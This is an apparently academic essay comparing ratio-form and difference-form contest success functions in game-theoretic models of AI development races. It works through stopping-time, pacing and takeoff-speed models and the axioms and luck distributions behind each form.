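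Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit conflicts under nearly ideal conditions, with full information, a uniform battlefield and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information or a tired victor, where the defeated side can keep something.

Choosing the difference form because AI developers have poor information about each other could count that fact twice, since the model already represents hidden capabilities separately from the CSF. Choosing it because of what a loser keeps could do the same, since the model already represents that through enmity. If full information favors the ratio form, as Hirshleifer's argument implies, a modeller should also hesitate to use the difference form for the public-information case.

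Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that, under the difference form, each unit of effort by a developer that is behind raises its chance of winning by more than the previous unit did, until it catches up. They reply that states will spend heavily to win an important race, citing NASA's share of over 4% of the US federal budget from 1964 to 1966. That spending is evidence of how much the United States valued winning, but not of whether the last dollar helped more or less than the first.

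### Solving the race again under the ratio form

A modeller would have to solve all three cases again to find out whether information has similar effects under the ratio form, because changing the CSF would change the safety levels developers choose as well as the final risk calculation.

The public case would need the most change if safety still subtracts a fixed amount from performance. Developers' choices would depend on their capability levels as well as the gap between them. The modeller would also have to set a minimum capability high enough to keep performance positive and check whether the results depend on that minimum.

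If safety instead takes a share of performance, only the ratio of the two capabilities matters. Doubling μ then doubles every capability and changes neither the odds nor the risk. The published comparison uses μ to describe how far apart developers are likely to be, so it would need a different measure, such as the largest possible ratio between the strongest and weakest developers' capabilities.

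For example, suppose each developer has capability 1 or 3 with equal probability, with k = x(1 − s), e = 1 and r = 2. If capabilities are public, developers with equal capabilities both choose a safety level of 0.50. When capabilities differ, the stronger developer chooses 0.66 and the weaker 0.40. The average risk is 45%. If each developer knows only its own capability, a developer with capability 3 chooses 0.62 and one with capability 1 chooses 0.46, and the risk is 43%.

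Private information is slightly safer here, as in the direct solutions of the difference form at m = 3 and m = 6. In the all-pay limit of this example, both risks are 67%. A general result would require repeating the comparison with lower enmity, other values of r and more varied capabilities, since changing μ alone changed the order of the risks under the difference form.

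## Difference-form races over when to stop and how fast to go

In the races so far, each developer chooses its safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms instead choose when to stop. Both advance their technology at the same constant speed, and each can stop at any time but cannot restart. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can end both firms' profits forever. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

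### How far two firms go

In Fudenberg and Koh's leading example, each firm earns a difference-form share of a prize that grows with its own technology x at rate β.

Suppose the firms are tied and one of them considers advancing by a small amount ε while its rival stands still. The prize grows by a fraction βε. The firm's share grows by a fraction m(1 − share)ε, which is mε/2 at a tie. With m = 1, for example, a lead of 0.1 raises the share from 50% to about 52.5%, a gain of 5%. Against these gains, the firm risks all its future profits with probability λε, where λ is the hazard. Advancing is therefore worthwhile as long as

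β + m/2 > λ.

If the hazard grows exponentially, so that λ = λ₀exp(κx), the two sides become equal at

T = (1/κ) ln((β + m/2)/λ₀).

When the formula gives a negative number, T is zero.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past T in any equilibrium. Once one firm stops at T, the other has no reason to continue, so either firm can end the race there by stopping, and neither gains from going further. Below T, the firms cannot agree to stop together, because either would do better by continuing alone.

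The stopping point also has a lower bound. A firm's proportional gain from advancing is smallest when its rival has no technology, and in this example that minimum is β + m/(exp(mx) + 1). The last firm to stop always has at least this much incentive to advance, so no equilibrium ends before the hazard reaches that level.

The table uses β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, as Fudenberg and Koh do in one of their plots. The last column, which we calculated from their formulas, gives the probability of a disaster by the time the firms reach the upper bound.

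| Decisiveness | Lower bound | Upper bound | Risk at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| m = 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| m = 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |

If the firms could commit to a common stopping point, they would choose 1.0 in every row. Two firms that advance together keep equal shares, so they gain only the growth of the prize, β. Each firm expects an extra gain of m/2 at its rival's expense, but neither gets it.

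The firms may stop before the upper bound. If one firm stopped at 2.0 when m = 2, its rival would continue only to about 2.8, where it would have 84% of the market and a further lead would add little. Conceding early can therefore shorten the race. Fudenberg and Koh examine an equilibrium in which one designated firm stops first. With these parameters, both firms stop at the upper bound when m is below about 1.8, but at different, earlier points when m is higher. In a revised version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that the firms stop together at the upper bound in every equilibrium if and only if doing so gives a higher payoff than stopping first at any earlier point.

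### The same race with a ratio-form share

Fudenberg and Koh do not solve their example with the ratio form, but only one term changes. For a tied firm, a small advance ε now raises its share by a fraction rε/(2x), so the upper bound solves

β + r/(2T) = λ₀exp(κT).

Under the ratio form, the contest's part of the incentive shrinks as both firms' technology advances. With r = 2, it falls from 1 when both have technology 1 to 0.25 when both have technology 4. Under the difference form, it stays at m/2 for evenly matched firms, however advanced they are.

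With the same β, κ and λ₀, the upper bound is 2.4 at r = 1, 2.9 at r = 2 and 3.6 at r = 4. The lower bound is 1.0 for every r, because a rival with no technology has no market share to lose.

The two forms can give opposite predictions about whether safer technology reduces the risk. If r is about 3.47, the ratio form gives the same upper bound as the difference form with m = 1, and therefore the same 78% risk. Under the difference form, halving the hazard at every level of technology raises the upper bound from 3.5 to 5.2, and the risk there rises to 83%. Under the ratio form, the same change raises the upper bound only to 4.7, and the risk there falls to 76%.

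Under the difference form, the firms always continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. With safer technology, they take longer to get there and accumulate more risk on the way. Under the ratio form, the incentive to continue weakens as their technology advances, so they stop at a lower hazard.

The contrast is sharper if the hazard is constant. Suppose it is 0.5 at every level of technology and β is 0.3. Under the difference form, the upper bound is zero if m is 0.4 or less, and there is no upper bound at all if m is larger. A tiny change in decisiveness can therefore separate an immediate stop from a race that may never end. Under the ratio form, the upper bound is

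T = r/(2(λ − β)),

which is 2.5 at r = 1 and 5 at r = 2. Whenever the constant hazard is above β, this is finite and positive.

The ratio-form result depends on where the technology scale starts. If the firms already had 5 units of technology when the danger began, the contest would add only 0.1 to the incentive at r = 1. The total incentive would be 0.4, below the hazard of 0.5, so both firms would stop immediately. The starting point does not affect the corresponding difference-form term, m/2.

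Whether the incentive fades also depends on what "technology", x, measures. In this model, x grows by the same amount in every period, as the logarithm of computing power does when computing power doubles steadily. If x is such a logarithm, the difference form is already a ratio form in computing power, and the incentive need not fade. It fades if customers respond to the ratio between competitors' values of x.

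The choice of form matters even more if a finished system remains dangerous after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that continuing development then adds only the increase in the hazard, since the firms bear the existing hazard either way. The right-hand side of the stopping condition becomes the hazard's rate of increase divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. If the hazard grows exponentially at κ = 0.4, the right-hand side cannot exceed 0.4. Under the difference form with β = 0.3, the condition therefore never holds if m is 0.2 or more, and the race has no upper bound. The ratio form with r = 1 and a discount rate of 0.1 still gives an upper bound of about 6.0.

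### Seeing a rival stop

A firm that stops without its rival noticing loses market share while the danger continues. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival learns of a stop after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, although there may also be equilibria in which they stop.

Their numerical example uses exponential profits in place of a contest success function. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. With a hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, stopping together is worth 10 times current profits and racing forever is worth about 1.2 times, so both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other do so. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay in seeing what the rival has done exceeds 15 units of time, although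 a continuing race would end in disaster after one unit on average. This delay alone is a weak explanation for racing when the danger is this great and both firms understand it.

Shorter delays create a milder problem. Each firm wants the other to stop first, so both may hold out past the upper bound. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is of the same order as the average delay. Their proof assumes that a rival's progress reduces a tied firm's profits by a proportion that does not shrink toward zero. This holds for the difference form, where the proportional loss is always m/2, but not for the ratio form, where it is r/(2x) and approaches zero as x grows. A similar guarantee may still hold under the ratio form, because the proof uses the assumption to show that joint delay is costly, which is also true whenever the hazard exceeds β.

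Doubts about the rival do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. In the same example, if news of a stop takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still coordinate on stopping together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. News then arrives soon enough that a firm loses little by racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, so neither firm stops without confirmation. Below 0.6, news arrives so quickly that a firm can be willing to stop first and wait for a rational rival to follow.

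### Slowing down without stopping

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume, and the danger begins only when the leader's capability exceeds safety. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety.

Profits in this model are again exponential. At a tie, however, a difference-form share has the same effect on profits as an exponential formula with a growth rate of β + m/2 from a firm's own progress and a loss rate of m/2 from its rival's. We can use this match to see what decisiveness does. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, the published conditions become:

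- Pacing is an equilibrium if λ ≥ (1 − g)β.
- Racing is an equilibrium if λ ≤ (1 − g)(β + m/2).

With g = 0.5, β = 0.3 and m = 1, pacing is an equilibrium when λ is at least 0.15, and racing is one when λ is at most 0.4. Doubling m raises the racing limit to 0.65. The pacing limit does not depend on m because tied firms have equal shares whether they race or pace. In this model, a more decisive contest therefore widens the range of hazards in which the firms could end up racing, but it doesn't rule out restraint.

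Decisiveness matters more when firms can hide their progress. Suppose a new model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag, so a firm can race in secret for that long before its rival responds. With λ = 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.4, firms can sustain pacing if the lag is at most about 3.0 units of time when m = 1, but only about 1.1 when m = 2. These limits are probably too strict for a true difference-form contest, because they are based on exponential profits, which have no ceiling, while a market share cannot exceed 100%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag.

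### A race for an earlier date

In Gan's model, labs choose how fast to go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Doing more capability research helps a lab finish sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

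Let V be the reduction in the industry's cumulative hazard when every lab delays by one more month. A V of 1% means a reduction of 0.01.

Suppose N labs are level and one of them speeds up slightly. Per month saved, three things change:

- The hazard rises by V/N, because each lab creates one Nth of the industry's hazard.
- The lab receives its payoff sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate δ.
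- Its chance of winning rises by m(N − 1)/N², the slope of the difference form at a tie.

The prize makes up a fraction q of everything the labs stand to gain, and the rest goes to them whoever wins. As a fraction of one lab's expected payoff, the better chance of winning is therefore worth mq(N − 1)/N. At an equilibrium the cost equals the gain, and multiplying by N gives

V = Nδ + mq(N − 1).

With three labs, δ = 0.25%, q = 0.5 and m = 0.075, the right-hand side is about 8.3%. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if its own delay would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by at least about 0.028, equivalent to a reduction of 0.083 if all three labs delayed. Under a common rule that set the same speed for every lab, the extra month would be worthwhile if the delay of all three lowered the hazard by at least 0.0025, because delaying the labs equally leaves their chances of winning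 unchanged.

Gan's calibration gives these results:

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half the decisiveness | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Twice the decisiveness | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| No contest (m = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving decisiveness lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, while doubling it raises the risk by only 6. The increase is small because labs must spend at least 5% on safety, which leaves at most 95% for capability research.

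Labs respond to safety improvements by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs then raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66%. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If such measures raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs would devote all their remaining computing power to capability research, and the risk would be 54%. A common rule on speed with the same safety share would lower the risk to 4%.

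One lab acting alone also reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If it adopts the common rule's 0.06% research share, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three follow the rule.

### Decisiveness fitted to an assumed speed

Gan calibrated the decisiveness m to 0.075 a month rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, calculated V at that speed, and chose the m that makes the racing condition hold. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether labs race because the contest is decisive. Any other reason for speed, such as a belief that the danger is small, would also raise the calibrated m.

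The 18 months and the 75% risk are also inputs. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as illustrative.

Even the assumed speed determines only the product mq. If the prize is worth half of the labs' total gains, m must be 0.075, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the prize is worth a quarter, m must be 0.15, and the same lead multiplies the odds by 6. If it is worth three quarters, m must be 0.05, and the lead multiplies the odds by 1.8. All three cases satisfy the same racing condition, so we can't infer from the labs' speed alone how decisive the contest is or how large the prize is.

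The assumed danger has a still larger effect. Gan repeats the calibration with a 25% catastrophe risk at full speed. V then falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, because a month of delay prevents less harm. Discounting and the labs' disregard for the risk they impose on others account for 0.75 percentage points of the 1.7%, leaving much less to be explained by the contest. The racing condition implies that m is just under 0.01 a month, about an eighth of its earlier value, so a one-year lead raises a lab's odds by only about 12%. The estimated value of a lead therefore falls sharply even though the labs still put 50% of their computing power into capability research.

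For some inputs, no value of m reproduces the assumed speed. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, a lab whose rivals choose 50% would do better either by slowing almost to zero or by racing as fast as it can. Gan points out that this does not mean the contest has stopped rewarding speed. If he keeps m at 0.075 instead of refitting it, labs race at the 95% limit when the takeoff period lasts 9 or 12 months at the reference speed.

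### How much of the risk the contest explains

Racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each lab ignores the harm its hazard does to the others. Gan measures how much each reason contributes by removing it from the model, but the result depends on which one he removes first.

If the contest is removed first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap to the common rule's 6%. If each lab is instead first made to count the whole hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap.

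The contributions overlap because each reason strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard will accept three times as much hazard for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. Either reason alone supports little research, which gets 0.33% of computing power without the contest and 3.1% when labs count their whole hazard. Gan averages over the two orders in which the reasons can be considered and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

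At the lower hazard, the risk is 25% when labs race and 3.8% under a common rule. The contest explains 69% of this gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, an average of 44%. Whether competition for the prize is the main cause of the extra risk therefore depends on both the assumed hazard and the order of removal.

Full and immediate publication of capability findings would remove both causes in Gan's model. All labs would work from the same technology and finish together, and each lab's research would advance everyone's hazard and everyone's arrival date in the same proportion. This result does not depend on the difference form, since any contest success function that treats labs alike gives equal chances to labs that arrive together. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some research private, which would restore part of the advantage of moving first.

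### A ratio form over dates

Suppose a lab's odds against a rival depend on the ratio of their arrival dates instead of the gap. If the labs finish after T₁ and T₂ months, the first lab's odds are (T₂/T₁)^r. Finishing slightly earlier now raises the logarithm of a lab's odds by r/T per month saved, so r/T replaces m in the racing condition:

V = Nδ + (r/T)q(N − 1).

At 18 months, r = 1.35 gives the same slope as Gan's m = 0.075. If every lab takes 36 months, the slope with r = 1.35 halves to 0.0375, because a month is a smaller part of a longer race, while the slope in the difference form stays at 0.075.

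Gan also fits his model to a 36-month takeoff period, again assuming that labs put 50% of their computing power into research. The required m rises by about 28%, from 0.075 to 0.096, while the required r would rise from 1.35 to about 3.5. If two modellers matched the same slope at 18 months and kept their parameters for the longer race, the one using r = 1.35 would predict much slower labs than the one using m = 0.075.

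Matching the slope does not guarantee the same outcome in the 18-month race. Under the ratio form, going faster shortens T and makes each further month more valuable. We recalculated V from Gan's published formulas and found that at a research share of 60%, the right-hand side of the racing condition is about 8.7% and V is about 8.6%, so a lab that has moved above 50% gains by going faster still. A lab that has moved slightly below 50% gains by slowing further. So although the condition holds at exactly 50%, that point is not an equilibrium.

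With the rest of the calibration unchanged, the three labs instead settle at a research share of about 27%, finish after about 22 months and face a catastrophe risk of about 67%. No value of r reproduces the assumed 50% share while q is one half, because only r = 1.35 satisfies the racing condition there.

The exponent r also depends on when the race starts. If it began a year before the takeoff period, the labs would finish after 30 months, and r would have to be 2.25 to give the same slope.

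## What axioms and models of luck say for each form

Gan's three competing labs face a 75% risk of catastrophe under the difference form and a 67% risk under a ratio form with the same slope. Nobody has data on finished AI races that could show which form is right, but economists have two other ways to compare the forms. They work out which general properties, or axioms, lead to each formula, and what kind of luck would produce it.

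### Three axioms and a general formula

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms from a short list of axioms. Let pᵢ be contestant i's chance of winning and kᵢ its performance. The chances cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The other axioms are:

- More effort helps: pᵢ rises with kᵢ and falls when a rival's performance rises.
- Names do not matter: if two contestants swap performances, they also swap chances of winning.
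- Third parties do not matter: the odds pᵢ/pⱼ depend only on kᵢ and kⱼ, whoever else competes.

If three contestants have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% and the third drops out, the last axiom requires the other two to win 62.5% and 37.5% of the time, because their odds must stay at 5 to 3. The axiom combines two of Skaperdas's conditions, that a smaller contest preserves the relative chances from the larger one and that the efforts of those left out don't affect it. Jia and colleagues trace the idea to Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of individual choice.

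These axioms are enough to fix the general shape of the contest success function. Write q(a, b) for the odds of a contestant with performance a against one with performance b. Because names do not matter, the same function q applies to every pair. Among three contestants with performances a, b and c, the first one's odds against the third equal its odds against the second times the second's odds against the third:

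q(a, c) = q(a, b) × q(b, c).

Now let b be a reference performance of 1 and define f(k) = q(k, 1). The equation becomes q(a, c) = f(a)/f(c), and since the chances add up to 1,

pᵢ = f(kᵢ) / (f(k₁) + … + f(k_N)).

The function f must be increasing, because more effort helps. Jia and colleagues call this the additive form.

The proof needs at least three contestants. With only two, the last axiom has no third party to exclude, and many other formulas satisfy the remaining axioms. Most AI race models have two developers, so the axioms support the formulas in those models only if the same rule would still hold after another developer joined.

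### Two kinds of invariance

Suppose that multiplying everyone's performance by the same number t leaves the chances of winning unchanged. Then f(ta)/f(t) must equal f(a)/f(1), and since f(1) = 1,

f(ta) = f(t) × f(a).

The only increasing functions with this property are powers, f(k) = k^r, which give the ratio form. For example, if twice a rival's performance gives odds of 8 to 1, then r is 3, and four times its performance must give odds of 64 to 1.

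Suppose instead that adding the same amount d to everyone's performance doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. If we rescale f so that f(0) = 1, the same reasoning gives f(a + d) = f(a) × f(d). The only increasing solutions are exponentials, f(k) = exp(mk), which give the logistic difference form. If a lead of one unit gives odds of 2 to 1, a lead of two units gives 4 to 1, and m is about 0.69.

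No increasing f satisfies both conditions, so a modeller who accepts the first three axioms has to give up at least one invariance. *New contest success functions*, a working paper from 2014, describes a family of forms that satisfy a mixture of the two. For example, suppose the chances stay the same when each k rises by t(wk + 1 − w), an increase that is partly proportional and partly the same for everyone. This change multiplies k + c by the same factor for every contestant, where c = (1 − w)/w. The additive form that ignores it therefore has

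f(k) = (k + c)^r.

Suppose each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to (performance + c)^r. With c = 0, this is the ratio form. As c and r grow together, with r = mc, it approaches the difference form. At c = r = 100, a contestant with performance 3 beats one with performance 2 with probability 72.6%, compared with 73.1% under the difference form with m = 1. The difference form is therefore nearly a ratio form in which all contestants start with the same large amount of performance, which the modeller has not counted.

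A modeller can use these theorems to see what a formula assumes, but not to show that any real contest satisfies the axioms. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, consider scale invariance desirable when effort is measured in money or battalions, because then the unit of measurement doesn't matter. But a modeller using the difference form can also change units, by rescaling m to match. Scale invariance is the stronger assumption that actually doubling everyone's effort would leave the odds unchanged, and only evidence can show whether it would.

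### Unequal contestants and races nobody wins

In 1998, Derek Clark and Christian Riis dropped the axiom that names do not matter. With scale invariance, the formula becomes

pᵢ = aᵢkᵢ^r / (a₁k₁^r + … + a_Nk_N^r),

where the weight aᵢ measures an advantage that does not come from effort. Jia and colleagues give the examples of a judge who favors one side and of a party to a lawsuit that has the truth on its side. If a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, the first of two contestants wins two thirds of the time when they perform equally.

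In the earlier ratio-form race, with r = 2, e = 1 and two developers of capability 1, both chose a safety level of 0.50. If developer 1 has this advantage, with a weight of 2, it raises its safety to 0.55 and its rival lowers its own to 0.46. Developer 1 then wins 59% of the time, instead of the 67% it would win if both stayed at 0.50, because it gives up part of its advantage for safety. The probability of disaster falls only from 50% to 49%.

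Pavlo Blavatskyy's 2010 axioms allow for a draw. With two contestants, his formula adds 1 to the denominator, as if nature were a third contestant with fixed effort. Under the lottery form, performances of 3 and 2 then give winning chances of 50% and 33%, with a 17% chance of a draw. Doubling both performances cuts the chance of a draw to 9%, so even the lottery form loses scale invariance once a draw is possible.

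### Difference forms without the third-party axiom

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages object to Skaperdas's condition that contestants keep the same relative chances of winning in a smaller contest as in the larger one. A football team may have no chance of winning a tournament and still be able to beat another weak team. Under this condition, if the other team has even a tiny chance of winning the tournament, the first team must lose every match between them.

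They replace this condition with a different link between the two contests. The logarithm of one contestant's odds against another in a direct match must equal the difference between their chances in the full contest. Each contestant with a positive chance then has

pᵢ = 1/N + h(kᵢ) − (average h),

where h converts performance into impact and N counts only the contestants with a positive chance. Impacts of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, for example, give chances of 53%, 33% and 13%. Skaperdas's condition would make the strongest beat the weakest in 80% of direct matches, while the new one makes it 60%.

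This solves the tournament problem but creates another. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages also apply their formula to two-player contests, where it becomes 1/2 plus half the gap in impact. There, the strongest contestant in the example would beat the weakest 70% of the time. So the formula cannot describe both the full contest and the direct matches that the axiom uses to define it.

Their work shows that a form based on differences can be scale-invariant. If h(k) = β ln k, a contestant's chance of winning depends only on the ratios between the contestants' performances. With two contestants and β = 1, a contestant leading 3 to 2 wins 70% of the time, and one with at least 2.72 times its rival's performance is certain to win. Under the logistic form, no lead makes victory certain. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages place the logistic form in the same family as the ratio form because it too satisfies Skaperdas's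 condition.

Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón proposed another scale-invariant alternative in 2015, in which the chance of winning depends on the relative difference between efforts. A simple function of this kind is

p₁ = 1/2 + (1/4) × (k₁ − k₂)/(k₁ + k₂).

A contestant that makes no effort against an active rival still wins 25% of the time.

### Hirshleifer's case for the difference form

When effort is costly, the logistic form allows peace between rivals, unlike the ratio form. Hirshleifer showed that the logistic form also allows surrender, whereas the ratio form has no equilibrium in which one side fights and the other commits nothing. He thought the side that surrenders keeps something because the victor has to spend resources finding and extracting the spoils.

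In his example of surrender, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and m is 0.04. The first side commits 65.8 and the second commits nothing. The second still wins 6.7% of the time, so its expected payoff is 6.7. Under the lottery form, the sides would commit 64 and 16. The second would win 20% of the time, but its expected payoff would be only 4 after subtracting its effort.

*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) works out when peace and each type of conflict occur. Peace is an equilibrium if the prize is worth no more than 4/m to either side. If it is worth more than that to one side, that side may fight while the other submits. When neither outcome is an equilibrium, at least one side has to randomize. In what Ewerhart calls insurgency, the stronger side commits a fixed amount and the weaker side randomizes between doing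 nothing and launching a large surprise attack. In war, both sides randomize. Cheaper or more effective weapons increase the effect of each unit of spending on the odds, so they can turn peace into conflict.

In the difference form, one more unit of effort changes both sides' chances by the same amount, whoever is ahead. If each unit of effort costs the same and the two sides value the prize differently, they cannot both be making their best choice while both exert effort. Ewerhart shows that in any equilibrium without randomizing, at most one side exerts effort. Ewerhart and Sun (2024), in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find the same with more contestants when luck plays a moderate or large part. Hirshleifer attributed this problem to the constant cost per unit. If each unit costs more than the one before, both sides can exert fixed, positive amounts of effort in equilibrium.

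### Replies to Hirshleifer

A modeller can allow for peace without using the difference form, for example by using the function (k + c)^r from above with r = 1, c = 25 and a prize of 100. From mutual peace, one unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point. That gain is worth one unit of the prize, which only offsets the effort, so neither side gains by starting a fight. A side that commits nothing against an opponent's 100 units wins 17% of the time.

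Scale invariance rules out peace. Multiplying both sides' efforts by the same number doesn't change their chances of winning, so against a rival that makes no effort, an effort of one millionth must win as often as an effort of one million. The smallest effort therefore brings the full advantage. Even under the simple function used to illustrate Beviá and Corchón's proposal, any effort against an idle rival would raise a side's chance from 50% to 75%, so a form can leave the idle side some chance of winning and still rule out peace.

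In the standard AI race, however, a developer with capability x that chooses total safety still has performance x − 1, which is above zero whenever x exceeds 1. Under the ratio form with r = 2 and e = 1, total safety is an equilibrium for two equal developers when x is at least 2. Hirshleifer's objection therefore applies fully only where precautions use up nearly all of a developer's capability.

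In Hirshleifer's example the weaker side holds back by giving up, whereas in the difference-form race with known capabilities and equal enmity, the leader holds back by being the more careful developer.

Others criticize the difference form for ignoring the size of the forces. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages quote Hirshleifer's own later admission that it gives 1,000 soldiers against 999 the same advantage as 3 against 2. He accepted that any reasonable allowance for chance would give the weaker side a better chance in the larger battle, as the ratio form does.

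Hirshleifer also argued that an extra unit of effort should help most when the two sides are level. Ewerhart proves that no smooth, scale-invariant form that treats both sides alike and always rewards effort can have this property. By symmetry, a 1% gain in strength is worth about the same just below a tie as just above it. But one extra soldier is a slightly smaller percentage of the force above the tie, so the return per soldier is already falling when the sides are level. A modeller therefore has to choose between this property and scale invariance, although the conflict matters little in decisive contests. With r = 10, for example, the ratio form is steepest when a side has 98% of its rival's strength.

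### Deriving the forms from luck

Suppose the winner is the developer with the highest total of performance plus luck. Each developer draws its luck independently, and the probability that it is below z is

exp(−exp(−mz)).

This is the Gumbel distribution from the previous section. The chances of winning can be found by setting Tᵢ = exp(−m × totalᵢ) for each developer, so that the highest total has the lowest T. The probability that Tᵢ exceeds t is exp(−t × exp(mkᵢ)), so Tᵢ is distributed like an exponential waiting time with rate exp(mkᵢ). As in the patent race behind the lottery form, each developer's chance of having the lowest T is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the difference form. Jia and colleagues credit this derivation to Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on individual choice.

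The ratio form follows if luck multiplies performance instead and the probability that luck is below z is exp(−z^(−r)), which Jia and colleagues call the inverse exponential distribution. If we redefine Tᵢ as (kᵢ × luckᵢ)^(−r), it is again an exponential waiting time, now with rate kᵢ^r, so the chances of winning follow the ratio form. Taking logarithms turns this multiplicative luck into additive Gumbel luck, so Drugov and colleagues treat Tullock's contest as a tournament with Gumbel noise.

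Jia and colleagues report that no other distribution of independent multiplicative luck gives the ratio form when there are more than two contestants. Other distributions can give it when there are only two, and in 1992 Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley obtained the lottery form by multiplying each side's effort by exponentially distributed luck. But if three contestants make efforts of 2, 1 and 1, exponential luck gives the first a 53% chance of winning rather than the lottery form's 50%. The first contestant's odds against each rival are 2.29 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 in a direct match, so the third-party axiom fails even though everyone's luck is independent.

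#### How much luck each form assumes

The derivations also show how much luck a given decisiveness m implies. Gumbel luck has a standard deviation of about 1.28/m. At m = 4, this is 0.32, or about a third of what a lab gives up by choosing total safety in the standard race. Gan's m of 0.075 a month implies a standard deviation of 17 months for each lab, while the takeoff period lasts only 18 months. This "luck" would have to include everything besides the arrival date that decides who wins the commercial prize, such as the quality of a lab's products.

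In the ratio form, luck shifts the logarithm of performance with a standard deviation of 1.28/r. A modeller who picks the lottery form (r = 1) for its simplicity is therefore assuming a great deal of luck, because a typical stroke of luck multiplies or divides performance by about 3.6, compared with about 1.5 when r = 3.

The Gumbel distribution is used partly for convenience. A normal distribution is more natural if luck is the sum of many small, independent influences, but it gives no simple formula for the chance of winning. For two equal developers with e = 1, replacing Gumbel luck at m = 4 with normal luck of the same standard deviation raises equilibrium safety from 0.50 to 0.57. The shape of the distribution matters much more for a developer that is far behind. At m = 1, a developer trailing by 5 units wins 0.67% of the time with Gumbel luck and 0.29% with normal luck.

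### When luck disappears

Both forms approach the all-pay form as luck vanishes. Their equilibria don't necessarily approach the all-pay equilibrium, so economists have checked those too.

*Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions* (Che and Gale, 2000) solves a family of contests at every level of decisiveness. In the two-sided version, the chance of winning is 1/2 plus b times the gap in effort, until one side is certain to win. According to Ewerhart, contestants in the equilibria it constructs randomize over a limited set of efforts, and each contestant's positive efforts are 1/b apart. With b = 0.05, a lead of 10 guarantees victory and the positive efforts are 20 apart. As b grows, the efforts move closer together, toward the continuous range of bids in an all-pay auction.

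Ewerhart proves that, for smooth distributions of luck such as the logistic, expected payoffs approach those of the all-pay auction. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the limits are 300 and 0. In Hirshleifer's example, with m at only 0.04, the payoffs are already 307 and 7.

Some contests give the same results as an all-pay auction even though luck still affects who wins. In *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, Alcalde and Dahm (2010) study forms that treat contestants alike and meet a condition on how strongly a percentage change in effort affects the chance of winning. They prove that these contests have an equilibrium in which rivalry uses up the whole gain from the prize, and describe this as a partial robustness result for the all-pay auction. The ratio-form contest discussed earlier is a simple case of full dissipation, since two equal contestants already spend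 the whole prize between them at r = 2.

Two contest success functions can produce similar payoffs but different behavior. In Hirshleifer's example, the weaker side surrenders and the stronger one commits 65.8. In the corresponding all-pay auction, the weaker side bids a quarter of the time and the stronger one bids 50 on average. This difference matters for AI race models because they are meant to predict safety levels, which determine the risk of disaster.

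These results also do not carry over directly to a race in which safety is the only cost. With a capability gap of 0.31 and e = 1, the leader's and follower's expected payoffs are 0.375 and 0.167 under the difference form with m = 4, compared with 0.31 and 0 under the all-pay form.

### Where the third-party axiom fails

Suppose developers A and B perform equally well, so each wins half the time. Developer C then joins, performing as well as A and B and using almost the same approach as B. The approach either works for both B and C or fails for both.

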